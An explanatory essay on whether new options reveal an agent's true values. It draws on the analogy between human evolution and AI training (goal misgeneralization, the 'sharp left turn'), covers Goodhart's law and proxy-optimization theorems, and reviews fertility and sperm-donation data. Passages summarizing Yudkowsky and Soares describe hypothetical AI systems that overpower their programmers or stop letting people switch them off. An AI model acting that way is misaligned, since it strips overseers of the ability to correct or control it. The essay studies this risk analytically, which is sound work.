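# Do new options reveal what a trained agent values? Proxy values, predicted defection and the evolution analogy

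## The claim that new options reveal what an agent values

Natural selection favoured human ancestors who left many copies of their genes. Their descendants want sex, good food, status and children, but hardly any of them want to copy their genes for its own sake. According to one argument in AI safety (the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm), such a mismatch can stay hidden while an agent has few options, but new options reveal it, as contraception did for humans. AI systems, on this argument, will show the same pattern as they grow more capable. Evolutionary psychologists made an early version of the point about humans around 1990. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) applied it to AI in two widely discussed essays in 2022.

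Suppose two women are each deciding whether to have sex with their partner tonight. The first is a forager living fifty thousand years ago. She has roughly two options, sex with some chance of pregnancy or no sex, and she chooses sex. An observer would learn very little from this about what she values, because she would have made the same choice if she wanted pleasure, closeness, a baby or more copies of her genes in the next generation. The second woman lives today and has contraceptive pills, so she can also choose sex with almost no chance of pregnancy, and she does. A woman who wanted pleasure or closeness would make that choice, but a woman who wanted a baby this month would not.

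The two women may want exactly the same things. The modern woman's choice is more informative because she has a larger *option set*, meaning the actions that an agent can take and knows it can take at a given time. For the forager, the same act served both pleasure and reproduction, so her choice could not show which of the two she wanted.

A single decision to delay having children is weak evidence that a woman isn't trying to spread her genes, because waiting until she has a house and savings may help her raise more children to adulthood. A lifetime of such decisions is harder to reconcile with that goal. The anthropologist Donald Symons (1990) observed in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* that most people in industrial societies knowingly have far fewer children than they could. They know they could have more because they see couples of ordinary means with very large families, but few people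 follow their example.

Observers can easily misread the motive of a creature that has few options. The linguist Derek Bickerton wrote that birds mating outside their pair usually aim to make babies, whereas human adulterers usually try to avoid them. In *Against Nature*, the psychologist Steven Pinker replies that birds, which have had no sex education and do no family planning, are trying to have sex. On his account, the bird and the human adulterer may well share a motive, but only the human can take steps to avoid having babies.

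### Drives that selection built

The *target* is the quantity that a selection or training process rewarded. For natural selection, the target is *inclusive genetic fitness*, an organism's success at spreading its genes, counting its effect on relatives who share them. How could natural selection reward fitness for millions of generations and still produce creatures who do not want it?

John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, explain how natural selection works in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992). Most random mutations that alter an organism's design are harmful, but a few happen to raise the number of copies that the design leaves on average, either through the organism's own offspring or through kin who probably carry the same feature. Those variants replace the alternatives, and further changes accumulate over many generations to produce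 features such as an eye or a taste for salt. Selection can't anticipate an individual's situation or adjust her behaviour to suit it. It only shaped the mechanisms she was born with, which tended to produce helpful behaviour in the situations her ancestors met often.

Such mechanisms can respond only to what an organism can detect. Symons's example is male sexual attraction. Men could not detect a woman's age directly, so selection could at most have equipped them to respond to visible features that were reliably correlated with age for a long stretch of the past. The same holds for fitness, which no ancestor could perceive. A *proxy* is something an agent values that was correlated with the target during selection or training but was not itself the target.

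Tooby and Cosmides therefore describe organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than fitness maximizers. An adaptation-executer acts on the drives it inherited, whether or not they serve fitness today. If it has goals at all, they are likely to be things like "stay warm" or "protect your infant". A fitness maximizer would work out, in each situation, which action spreads its genes most, and take that action. Tooby and Cosmides give the example of a woman, Susan, who salts her eggs. They would ask what mechanism makes people like salt, and how that mechanism helped people who needed salt and could seldom get it, whereas someone who believes in fitness maximizers would ask how the salt helps Susan reproduce.

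Robin Dunbar, an evolutionary researcher whom Symons quotes at length, disagreed. He suggested that the variety of animal social life comes from a single underlying rule, something like maximizing the number of offspring one rears to maturity. Symons answers that no brain could run on such a rule, any more than a chess program could consist of the single instruction to win, which is correct but doesn't help in choosing a move. This is a good argument against a brain that contains *only* the fitness goal, but it does not show that nobody can adopt that goal. Selection did not make it a standard part of human psychology, but the occasional person adopts it anyway. Pinker himself mentions a fertility doctor who inseminated patients with his own semen.

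Symons also had an early form of the idea about new options. He wrote that evolutionarily novel environments amount to "a series of natural experiments" on human nature. He cites the anthropologist R. C. Bailey's work on the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, who had only recently been introduced to tobacco and cannabis. About half the men and a third of the women smoked. Bailey knew Efe who walked four and a half hours to a village, worked there for two hours and walked back the same day, for a supply that would last twelve hours. Heavy smokers ended up with fewer goods, and Efe men with fewer goods were less likely to obtain wives. Symons thinks no one should look for a hidden reproductive benefit here. The smoking is useful to a researcher because it exposes brain mechanisms in a way that forest life never had.

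Symons was studying mechanisms, though, and moving from mechanisms to values takes an extra assumption. Anyone who says that contraception *revealed* what people value is assuming that they valued it beforehand. But a new environment can change an organism as well as expose what was already in it. Pregnancy sickness, which may protect embryos from toxins, is a possible example of change from Symons's own essay. It is reportedly absent in a few cultures, nearly all with maize-based diets, perhaps because a vitamin deficiency stops it from developing.

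### The argument as Yudkowsky and Soares put it

Developers train many AI systems by a procedure that, like selection, favours whatever scores well in the situations that come up during training. They score the system's outputs, and an algorithm called gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the system's internal numbers in whichever direction would have improved the score. The resulting system might have the goal of scoring well, or it might equally have some other goal that led to the same behaviour in training. Developers could not tell which from the score alone. Researchers use the term *goal misgeneralization* for cases where a trained system competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that differs from the one its training rewarded.

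Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, includes this claim in a long list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence, AI with broad abilities at or above the human level, will kill everyone. He writes that training hard on an exact, simple score does not create an internal representation of that score that the system keeps pursuing when its surroundings change, and he cites humans as proof. He adds that a more intelligent system has "new external options", and probably even more new internal ones, so trouble may be absent at a safe level of intelligence and appear at a dangerous one. The option that worries him most is overpowering the programmers. A system first considers that option seriously when it expects to succeed, so developers who learn its values only then are already in danger.

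He reads human history in the same way. By his rough figures, farming arrived about 40,000 years into the 50,000-year rise of modern humans, and even farming did not lead people away from the target. That happened later, in a fast burst of changes that included contraception. So a long record of good behaviour gives little reassurance if the options that would test it come at the end.

But the same passage lists other changes in that burst: people began to reflect on themselves far more, and culture shaped them far more. These changed the people as well as their options. If a modern couple wants two children partly because their culture taught them to want two, then the pill let them act on a new wish, and their choice is poor evidence about what their ancestors valued. Anyone who wants to infer *present* values from choices made under new options has to separate these effects, though Yudkowsky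 does not need to, since any of them would be a problem in an AI system.

*A central AI alignment problem*, which Soares published the same year, gives the argument its best-known name, the "sharp left turn". Alignment here means that a system pursues what its developers intend. Soares expects that some AI system will eventually become good at physics, bioengineering and psychology well beyond anything in its training, and that its alignment will turn out to be shallow "in the same stroke". His illustration starts with apes, who eat because they are hungry and mate because it feels good. They could not have done either for the sake of fitness, because they could not reason about fitness. Their human descendants can, so they could decide when to eat and mate by calculating how to spread their genes. Instead they invented condoms, and they would fight anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment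 of food. The new option in this version is partly a new way of choosing, the deliberate pursuit of fitness, which humans passed up and apes never had.

Both writers give much the same reason why abilities should carry over to new situations when goals do not. A false belief leads to failed predictions, so training corrects it. Many different tasks also teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so a system that learns them in one place can use them in another. But if a goal agrees with the score on every training case and departs from it only elsewhere, training has no error to correct. Soares imagines a company whose systems answer moral questions well and let designated characters remove them from video games. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then the system's abilities increase sharply, and it keeps what it learned about accurate thinking but loses its willingness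 to let people switch it off.

### Three claims that travel together

The most modest claim in the argument is that proxy values *can* diverge from a target. One clear example, such as the Efe smokers, is enough to establish it. Critics can accept this claim even if they reject the rest of the argument.

A stronger claim is that human values have already diverged from fitness. *Defection* here means choosing an option that serves the proxy at the target's expense. The word doesn't imply a broken promise, since nobody promised to maximize fitness. The expense can be a *fall in the target*, where the new option leaves the target less well served than before the option appeared, or a *missed gain*, where the target is less well served than it could have been, whether or not it fell.

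The difference accounts for much of the quarrel in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a written dialogue between Jacob Cannell, who thinks evolution did well by this measure, and an opponent. Cannell counts copies of human genes. He says that if a typical great ape species scores 1, humanity scores over ten thousand, so any gap between human desires and fitness has done little harm. His opponent asks how many copies a modern person could leave by trying, and points out that few men are interested in donating sperm. Both can be right, since Cannell is describing a species whose fitness hasn't fallen and his opponent is describing individuals who miss chances to raise theirs. Cannell also disputes that acting on proxies is a defect. He argues that pursuing proxies is the *best* available way for a brain that runs on about twenty watts to serve fitness.

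Yudkowsky and Soares care most about the claim that AI systems' values will differ from what their developers intended, with very bad results. The human case, even on their reading of it, does not establish this without further premises. Soares himself has complained that people conflate these claims. He hopes it is uncontroversial that humans do not literally optimize for fitness and regularly trade it off against other things. He grants that there is more room for argument about a stronger thesis, that if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include fitness, the future would not be particularly good. One can accept this conditional and still doubt that training will produce an AI system whose objectives are so loosely tied to what its developers care about. Soares also treats as separate the question of whether an AI would pick up niceness and fairness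 from living among other agents, as humans may have done, and he thinks it would not by default.

A system with poor values may do little damage if it has few options. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accordingly describes an approach to safe development that relies on developers controlling both a system's motivations and its options.

### The two disputed questions

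Cannell and his opponent disagree about whether a defection that has not happened yet can be evidence about what an agent values now. Some of the boldest claims about humans concern choices that nobody has faced, such as whether to accept *mind uploading*, the hypothetical transfer of a person's mind to a computer, leaving the body and its DNA behind. Cannell considers appeals to such choices speculative and circular, while his opponent thinks that people's present aims already support the forecast. The disagreement depends largely on whether someone who has never had the option can still have a *disposition* to take it, that is, whether there is a present fact about what they would do in stated conditions, including conditions that have not occurred. The problem is more serious with AI systems, because people want evidence before the dangerous option exists. Soares admits that his view has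 the "inconvenient property" that sceptics are likely to stay sceptical until it is too late, since most of the early warning he expects is evidence that everyone has already seen. He says that a better technical understanding of intelligence, among other things, could change his mind.

The other dispute is over whether the human case is evidence about AI at all. Yudkowsky considers it the only observed instance of an outer process producing a general intelligence, and he is impatient with people who prefer to reason from other data. MIRI's later edition of *AGI Ruin* keeps the passage almost word for word. A commenter on Soares's post replied that AI development will resemble human evolution in some ways and differ in others, and that any solution to alignment will exploit one of the differences, so the comparison with humans cannot by itself distinguish good proposals from bad ones. Some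 writers hold the reverse of the 2022 thesis, that alignment generalizes *further* than capabilities. Steven Byrnes reviews both positions in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* and ends up mostly pessimistic. He traces part of the disagreement to each side's assumptions about how far AI systems will act on their own and how closely people will supervise them.

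## Why past choices may not tell a goal from its proxy

We can't tell from the forager's choice to have sex fifty thousand years ago whether she wanted pleasure or descendants. To make this precise, suppose each option has a score V for how much the agent wants it and a score O for how well it serves the target. The agent always takes the option with the highest V.

Now suppose that in every option set the agent has faced, the option with the highest V also had the highest O. An agent that cared only about O would have made the same choices. An observer who has only a complete record of those choices cannot tell which kind of agent made them, and a longer record of the same kind would not help. This is true even if V and O rank the other options in each set differently.

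Suppose an ancestor has three options, scored as (V, O): idle (1, 0), forage (2, 1) and mate (6, 3). She mates, and so would an agent that wanted only to spread its genes. If no mate is around, both forage. V and O rank the three options in the same order, so the two agents will make the same choice from any subset of them.

A new option separates the ancestor from the fitness maximizer only if it beats mating on one score and falls short of it on the other. Ignoring ties, the ancestor switches to the new option if its V is above 6, and the fitness maximizer switches if its O is above 3. If the option is better on both scores, both agents switch, and if it is worse on both, both stay with mating, so the choice doesn't reveal which agent is choosing.

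### Adding one option at a time

Option D scores (8, 0). The ancestor likes it more than anything she had before, but it does nothing for the target. Option E scores (1, 10), so it serves the target very well, but she barely wants it. Option F scores (7, 5) and is better than mating on both measures. The table shows what happens when new options are added to the original three.

| Added to the old options | She takes | O she gets | Highest O on offer | Missed gain |
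|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | mate | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | D | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| E | mate | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| F | F | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| D and F | D | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Taking D lowers the target from 3 to 0. Refusing E leaves it at 3 but misses a gain of 7. Taking F raises it to 5. A fitness maximizer would have refused D and taken E, so each of those two choices shows that she is not one, but her choice of F does not show whether she is.

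If the old options are still available, a fall always comes with a missed gain, because she could have kept doing what she did before. But she can also miss a gain without a fall. When E and F are both on offer she takes F, so the target rises from 3 to 5 while she passes up another 5. Humanity is in roughly this position in the dispute between Jacob Cannell and his opponent. In an earlier post, *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell uses a much more lenient standard, on which misalignment counts as a failure only if the species goes extinct, so a fall from 3 to 1 would pass. All these verdicts take the O scores as settled, although people dispute what evolution's target was.

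When D and F are both available, she takes D, because 8 is more than 7. If F appears first and D appears a thousand years later, the target score goes from 3 to 5 and then to 0. Anyone watching before D appeared would have seen new options help the target, and would have seen this for longer if several options like F had come one after another, each a little better on both scores. So widening the option set can help the target for a long time before it hurts.

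More options never lower the V she gets, since she can always repeat her old choice. They can lower O, but the fall need not last. If an option scoring (9, 6) appeared after D, she would choose it over D, and O would recover to 6.

### Goodhart's law and extreme options

I made up D's scores, as it were, to cause trouble, so one might ask whether options like it are likely to exist.

Work on Goodhart's law offers some reasons to expect them. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind such breakdowns, of which *extremal Goodhart* is closest to the case of D. Choosing whatever scores highest on a proxy leads to situations unlike those in which the proxy and the goal were correlated, and the correlation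 may not hold there.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways for this to happen. In the first, which they call model insufficiency, the relationship was always an approximation, but the terms it left out were too small to notice in the ordinary range. Among the ancestor's old options, for example, O is close to half of V. That rule predicts 0.5, 1 and 3, and the true values are 0, 1 and 3. For D, however, it predicts 4, and the true value is 0. In the second, a change in regime, the rule was correct where people learned it, but a different rule applies past some boundary. Their example is wind speed, which depends on height differently below and above the top of the atmospheric boundary layer.

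Leaving the familiar range isn't always harmful. F also lies outside it, and the rule of thumb *underestimates* F's value to the target. Extremal Goodhart also doesn't cover every human case. It fits a taste for sugar well, because sugar was scarce for our ancestors and is now cheap enough for people to eat harmful amounts. Contraception is arguably a better example of causal Goodhart, where someone's intervention changes the link between proxy and goal, because couples who use it deliberately break the link between sex and pregnancy.

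Regressional Goodhart, the mildest of the four mechanisms, occurs when selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will be worse players than their height suggests, but ordinary statistics can correct for that. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as the selection gets stronger.

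The effect of selecting strongly on a proxy depends on how often the proxy is wildly wrong. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a proxy that equals the goal plus some error. If the errors follow a bell curve, Goodhart's law holds only in a very weak form. If enormous errors are common enough, and more common than enormous values of the goal, then among the top-scoring options a higher proxy score goes with a *lower* value of the goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the full range of cases, in which further optimization stays useful, becomes useless or does harm.

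An agent choosing the best of a million options selects harder than one choosing the best of ten. Whether the target benefits depends on why the most attractive options are so attractive. They may be unusually good for the target, like F, or mismatches, like D. A record of choices among the old ten options is not enough to tell which.

### A theorem about incomplete proxies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that under certain conditions, pursuing a proxy must eventually turn from helping to doing harm. In their model, a human cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Only a robot acts, and it maximizes a fixed proxy that includes only some of the attributes and also treats more of each as better.

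Their example is a website that ranks content. The designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and overall utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. The designers tell the system to raise only ad revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total utility of 16. The system trades diversity and well-being for revenue and engagement. When all four reach 5, utility is 20, the highest possible, but the system continues because its proxy can still rise. If diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero, revenue and engagement end at about 7.1 each, and utility is about 14.1, less than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found an eventual loss for every pair of attributes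 the designers might have picked.

They first prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its proxy is at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could get a higher score by slightly lowering a missing attribute and using the freed resources to raise one in the proxy. They point out that such a state is not necessarily bad for the human, so a guarantee of harm needs two further conditions.

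The first condition is that, for any level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good must be compact. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than the chosen level. The second is that at least one attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough. If both hold, optimizing *any* incomplete proxy eventually takes utility below any chosen level. In the website example, a floor of zero kept the loss to about two points.

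Compactness usually holds when each attribute brings diminishing returns, but it can fail without them. Suppose utility is 2A + B, A and B together may not exceed 10, and the robot's proxy includes only A. The robot can trade each unit of B for a unit of A, which is worth twice as much to the human, so the human gains for as long as the robot continues. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that compactness is necessary for their general guarantee. Without it, there is some incomplete proxy that a robot can pursue to the limit while utility keeps returning to a certain level.

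The result also changes if the robot or the human behaves differently. If the robot holds every missing attribute constant, and its proxy matches the human's utility for the others, each gain in the proxy is a real gain. Letting the human revise the proxy does not by itself guarantee a gain, because a robot might wreck a missing attribute for a tiny improvement in its score. With the worst such robot, the human can guarantee no better result than switching it off immediately and gaining nothing. But if the robot wastes no resources, and the human builds the proxy from the attributes that currently bring the most utility for the resources they use, small enough steps are sure to help. The human then has to update the proxy before the robot has moved too far.

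The theorem fits human evolution only in part. People who pursue food and status may neglect other things that fitness requires, much as the website neglects well-being. But in the model, the attributes included in the proxy never stop being valuable, and all the harm comes from neglecting the others. With contraception, the pleasure itself stops serving fitness. Natural selection can also revise people's drives, though this takes generations. And the theorem doesn't specify when the turn happens, so it can't be used to tell whether a particular agent is near it.

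### Capability and small errors

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, relate the turn to how capable the agent is. An untrained robot that moves at random falls over and does little harm, whereas a very capable robot maximizing an arbitrary score might rearrange the world to get it. They prove that such a capable agent is safe only if its proxy contains at least a certain amount of information about what the designer wants. The amount can be enormous because any given safe outcome may be out of reach, so the proxy has to steer the agent to another safe one, and then perhaps to another. They also prove a result they call "Goldilocks' Law", which says that, under a mild condition, even a proxy with very little information can beat uninformed behaviour if designers limit how hard the agent optimizes it.

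The lower bound on information makes the strong assumption that each outcome's value is independent of every other's, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about similar ones. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the result to agents that can generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between them. Real preferences probably have more structure than that. Hunger, for example, leads people to eat nourishing foods that none of their ancestors had seen. The result therefore supports the general pattern, in which a proxy first helps and then harms, better than it supports any estimate of how much information a safe proxy needs.

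A proxy can also be nearly right and still make an agent do very badly at the true goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can reach a terminal goal worth a large reward, M, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. It can also wait at a stepping stone on the way to the goal. The proxy matches the true reward everywhere except at the stepping stone, where it gives M/20. An agent maximizing its average proxy reward stays at the stepping stone forever, because a small steady reward averages more than a large but very rare one. Sex, food and status were stepping stones to fitness in this sense.

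### What an observer can learn from new environments

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function, a numerical description of what it wants, from its behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes an agent that always takes the shortest path through a maze to a spot x. It may want only x, or it may also want a spot y that lies on some of the shortest paths. An experimenter can find out by moving the walls. In one rearranged maze, the agent's route shows that it also values y. In another, it goes to y instead of x when x is at least eleven steps away and y is at most four.

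Some ambiguity remains after any number of such experiments, because doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, changes no choice in any maze. Amin and Singh regard this as a difference of units and ignore it. An experimenter who can design any environment can resolve the remaining ambiguity with few experiments, since the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

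Their method includes offering gambles, which can distinguish the ancestor from the fitness maximizer without any new invention, because a gamble can present a new choice between old outcomes. Suppose she can either forage or take a gamble that gives her a one-in-four chance of mating and otherwise leaves her idle. The gamble is worth 2.25 to her on average, against 2 for foraging, so she gambles. Measured by the target, the gamble is worth only 0.75 on average, against 1 for foraging, so the fitness maximizer forages.

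Under somewhat different assumptions, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that two suitably different environments are typically enough to identify the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) points out that ambiguity about the reward does no harm if all the reward functions that fit the evidence lead to the same outcomes in the intended use. This condition held for the forager and her neighbours until options like D and E appeared.

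These results help the argument that new options reveal values, because they show that the right ones can do so in principle. But they rely on a known link between what the agent wants and what it does. Amin and Singh, for instance, assume that the agent always acts optimally, whereas real people overlook things, misjudge them and give in to pressure.

### Rival explanations of a neglected target

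Suppose the ancestor declines E, the option with an O of 10. She may do so because she doesn't want to spread her genes, but there are at least four other possible reasons.

| Explanation | What it means here | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | She doesn't know about E, or doesn't know what it does for the target | She takes E once she understands it |
| Cost | E takes too much time, money or health | She takes E once it is cheap |
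| Social constraint | Other people would punish or shame her | She takes E when nobody will find out, or where nobody objects |
| Inability | She cannot carry E out | She tries and fails, or takes E once someone gives her the means |
| Values | She doesn't want the target enough to choose E | She still declines when E is known, cheap, private and easy |

An observer has to remove all these obstacles at once, or at least keep track of which remain. One commenter on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* notes that many people who understand inclusive genetic fitness, and know that donating eggs or sperm would serve it, still don't donate. This largely rules out ignorance, but cost or social constraint could still explain their choice. The same commenter imagines men spending their life savings to become sperm donors, which would be good evidence that they valued the target.

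If the ancestor declined E because of a drawback, we need to know whether that drawback would have lowered her fitness. If E damaged her health enough to lose her 8 points of O elsewhere, its net contribution would be 2, and a fitness maximizer would decline it too. If E were merely unpleasant, a fitness maximizer would put up with the unpleasantness, so declining for that reason would be evidence about her values. The same distinction applies to shame, since banishment from the group could lower her fitness, whereas embarrassment alone might not.

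Fewer of these questions arise when she takes D. She must have known about D and been able to take it, but she may have misunderstood its effect on the target, or others may have pressured her. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain why people use contraception, since they usually use it to avoid pregnancy.

Culture may also have changed what people wanted as new options arrived, whereas researchers can give an AI system a new option without changing the system itself.

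Even a perfect set of such tests would not rule out that the agent wants the target but is bad at pursuing it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot uniquely separate an agent's values from its way of planning, however many environments one observes. In an extreme case, an agent that wants the opposite of V and always picks the option it likes least behaves exactly like one that wants V and chooses well. Preferring the simpler explanation does not solve the problem either, so an observer has to assume something about what counts as a mistake. When someone understands a cheap, private and easy option and declines it year after year, the observer needs only the modest assumption that people don't keep making the same simple mistake forever.

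## What people do with reproductive options they already have

Contraception lets people have sex without having children, so it serves a proxy without the target, like option D in the made-up example. Egg and sperm donation is like option E. It serves the target without most of the proxies, because donors can have genetic children without sex, a partner or a child to raise. Both have been available to millions of people for decades, so we can look at what those people chose.

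### Contraception and births

According to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), the world's fertility rate is 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. This rate is the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime if, at each age, she had them at the rate that women of that age do now. In more than half of all countries it is below 2.1, the level at which a population keeps a constant size in the long run without migration. More than two-thirds of humanity live in countries below that level, according to the Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy?*

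Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) includes an abstract by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who think humanity's fertility is now probably below replacement for the first time. They separated a trend common to 236 countries from each country's own trend, and found that 219 of the country trends pointed downwards and none was levelling off. The fall has been largest in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women. They say none of the usual explanations can account for this pattern, and conjecture that modern life makes it hard to have a third child and easy to have none.

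Modern contraception can't be the whole explanation for small families, because birth rates began to fall long before it existed. The contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960, but *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility* (Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues, 2002) dates the first clear declines in most of Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand to between 1880 and 1920, and in France to the start of the nineteenth century.

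Jacob Cannell writes in a footnote to *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that devices like condoms are at least 5,000 years old, that several ancient civilizations used contraception, and that many tribal peoples knew of herbal methods. He thinks humans have probably had such knowledge from the beginning, although he expects that cultures discouraging its wide use would have tended to spread.

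If he is right, something besides people's options must have changed in the last two centuries. Perhaps children became more costly to raise, or people came to want fewer of them. This makes it harder to say that contraception *revealed* values that had been there all along. But it doesn't support the idea that our ancestors wanted to spread their genes. An ancient couple who took herbs to avoid a pregnancy also chose sex without a baby, unless they were only spacing their children so that more would survive.

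The ancient methods were also presumably much less reliable than modern ones, so the number of children people had while using them is poor evidence of how many they wanted. A couple who relied on herbs and had six children may have wanted two. Kaplan and colleagues say that effective birth control has reduced the number of families who have more children than they want, so much of what was new about modern birth control was its reliability.

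Kaplan and colleagues argue that many people now have fewer children than they wanted, because long education and a long search for the right partner lead them to put off having children until they are less fertile. If a woman wanted three children and had one, her family size understates how much she valued children. But Kaplan and colleagues also think that the number Americans *aim* for has dropped to about two, and delay can't explain that. Most American couples could afford to raise more than two children to adulthood. Either they don't want as many descendants as possible, or they expect a small family to produce more descendants in the end.

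### Men's status, sex and children

Researchers have also looked for the point at which a proxy stops serving the target. Status is a good proxy to study because high-status men in many pre-industrial societies had more children than other men. In modern societies this link often weakens or disappears.

Pérusse (1993), in *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies*, studied a representative sample of French-Canadian men and compared their social status with their actual and *potential* fertility. He measured actual fertility in a way he considers more reliable than the usual one. He estimated potential fertility from how often each man had sex, which roughly indicates how many conceptions to expect if nobody used contraception.

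Status did not predict how many children a man had, but it accounted for as much as 62 per cent of the variation in potential fertility, a correlation of nearly 0.8. Pérusse says that many traditional societies show a very similar pattern for mating. He concludes that, without contraception and monogamy, high-status men in industrial societies would have substantially more children than other men.

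The correlation is remarkably strong for a study of human behaviour, but there are reasons for caution. "As much as" suggests that some of his comparisons gave lower figures. Researchers generally have to ask men how often they have sex, and men who care about status may exaggerate. If the figures are roughly right, though, higher status still led to more sex, which no longer led to more children.

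The result is weaker evidence of what these men *wanted*. Their partners may have decided to use contraception, so although its use may reflect values, Pérusse's comparison can't show whether those values were the men's or their partners'. A man might also have wanted children with several women but been unable to have them because of the law, his wife or his reputation. Monogamy is a social constraint, one of the rival explanations for why someone might pass up a gain in fitness.

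### Whether small families pay off later

Having as many children as possible is not always the best way to have many descendants. Mace, in *When not to have another baby*, illustrates this with a "Darwinian demon" who reproduces at the maximum rate but would fail in the real world. A forager with eight hungry children may have fewer grandchildren than her sister with five healthy ones.

Some researchers think that modern parents are in the same position. A couple with two children can pay for a good education, which may lead to wealth that may allow later generations to have large families. If so, the couple is doing what a fitness maximizer would do. Several theoretical models predict this.

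Kaplan and colleagues think that modern families are small because of an evolutionary mismatch. Among foragers, nearly all wealth was food. Women who ate well became pregnant more easily, so extra income led to more children. Money and land have no such effect on women's hormones. People also evolved to adjust how much they invest in each child according to how well skills pay, and modern labour markets reward years of schooling. So parents invest more in each child, and in their own education, than would maximize their fitness. On this account, wanting one's children to do well is itself a proxy for fitness.

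A 1995 study of men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, by Kaplan, Lancaster and two colleagues has been cited as evidence that modern fertility doesn't maximize fitness. Like several other studies, it found no sign that people with fewer children had more grandchildren. But its data stopped at the next generation, and the benefits of wealth might take longer to appear. Critics have also objected that the sample was all men, recruited opportunistically.

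Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, had much better data. They started with 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929. They used Swedish registers to follow 96 per cent of this cohort, and all their registered descendants, up to 2009. They also knew the social class of the cohort's parents and how many children those parents had.

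To count descendants from different generations together, they estimated how many more children each living descendant would have, given age, sex and children so far. They then multiplied this number by the share of genes the descendant had inherited from the original cohort member, which is a half for a child, a quarter for a grandchild and so on. For example, a granddaughter expected to have 1.2 more children added 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.3 to her grandparent's total.

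Goodman and colleagues found that the more children someone had, the higher the total, in an essentially straight line across the whole range of family sizes, including the largest. This was true whether the cohort member came from a high-status or a low-status family. The best number of children for fitness was therefore far above these people's average of 1.7, whereas if small families increased fitness, people with a moderate number of children should have had the highest totals.

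Small families did bring other advantages. Goodman and colleagues found that cohort members whose parents had one or two children did better at school, by a third of a standard deviation, than those whose parents had seven or more. They were also much more likely to go to university and had higher incomes as adults. Some of the advantage reached the original parents' great-grandchildren, though it shrank with each generation. Family size explained an extra 2.0 per cent of the variation in the children's education, 1.1 per cent in the grandchildren's and 0.3 per cent in the great-grandchildren's.

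So raising a large family lowered school marks and income, but it did not reduce the number of descendants in the long run. A fitness maximizer would accept that drawback, as it would accept the drawback of option E. The Swedish parents who did not accept it may have wanted successful children more than they wanted many descendants.

The study has some weaknesses as a test. Family sizes weren't assigned at random, and healthy couples may have had both more children and hardier descendants. If so, the straight line overstates how much one more child would have increased a particular couple's fitness. Goodman and colleagues also counted only direct descendants, whereas inclusive genetic fitness includes the effects of helping relatives. A childless aunt who paid for her nieces' upbringing scores zero on their measure. Sweden also has a generous welfare state, so children from large families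 may fare worse elsewhere. Still, the theory that small families are adaptive depends on a fitness benefit, and the study found no sign of one in four generations of good records.

The Swedish data also complicate Pérusse's finding that status no longer predicts how many children people have. Men from low-status families were more likely to remain childless, so cohort members from high-status families still had slightly more children. Family status made no difference to how many children the cohort's children had. By 2009, the cohort's grandchildren had fewer children if the family had started out with high status, because high-status lineages had their children later. The link between status and fertility has weakened, but it hasn't disappeared everywhere or for everyone.

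### Donating eggs and sperm

A man who donates sperm can have genetic children whom other people will feed, house and educate for twenty years. Someone who wanted only to spread his genes would be eager to donate.

Yudkowsky and Soares use this example in *A lot of people want kids*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that people compete far more for promotions and places at Ivy League universities than to donate sperm or eggs, and that sperm and egg banks pay donors rather than charging them. They add that most tyrants did not try to use their power to have thousands of children.

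Sperm banks need very few men, because one donor can supply many families. If one man in a hundred badly wanted to spread his genes and knew how easily he could do it by donating, there would probably be a long queue of volunteers, and a bank could charge them to donate. Since banks pay donors instead, such men must be rarer than one in a hundred, or something must be keeping them away.

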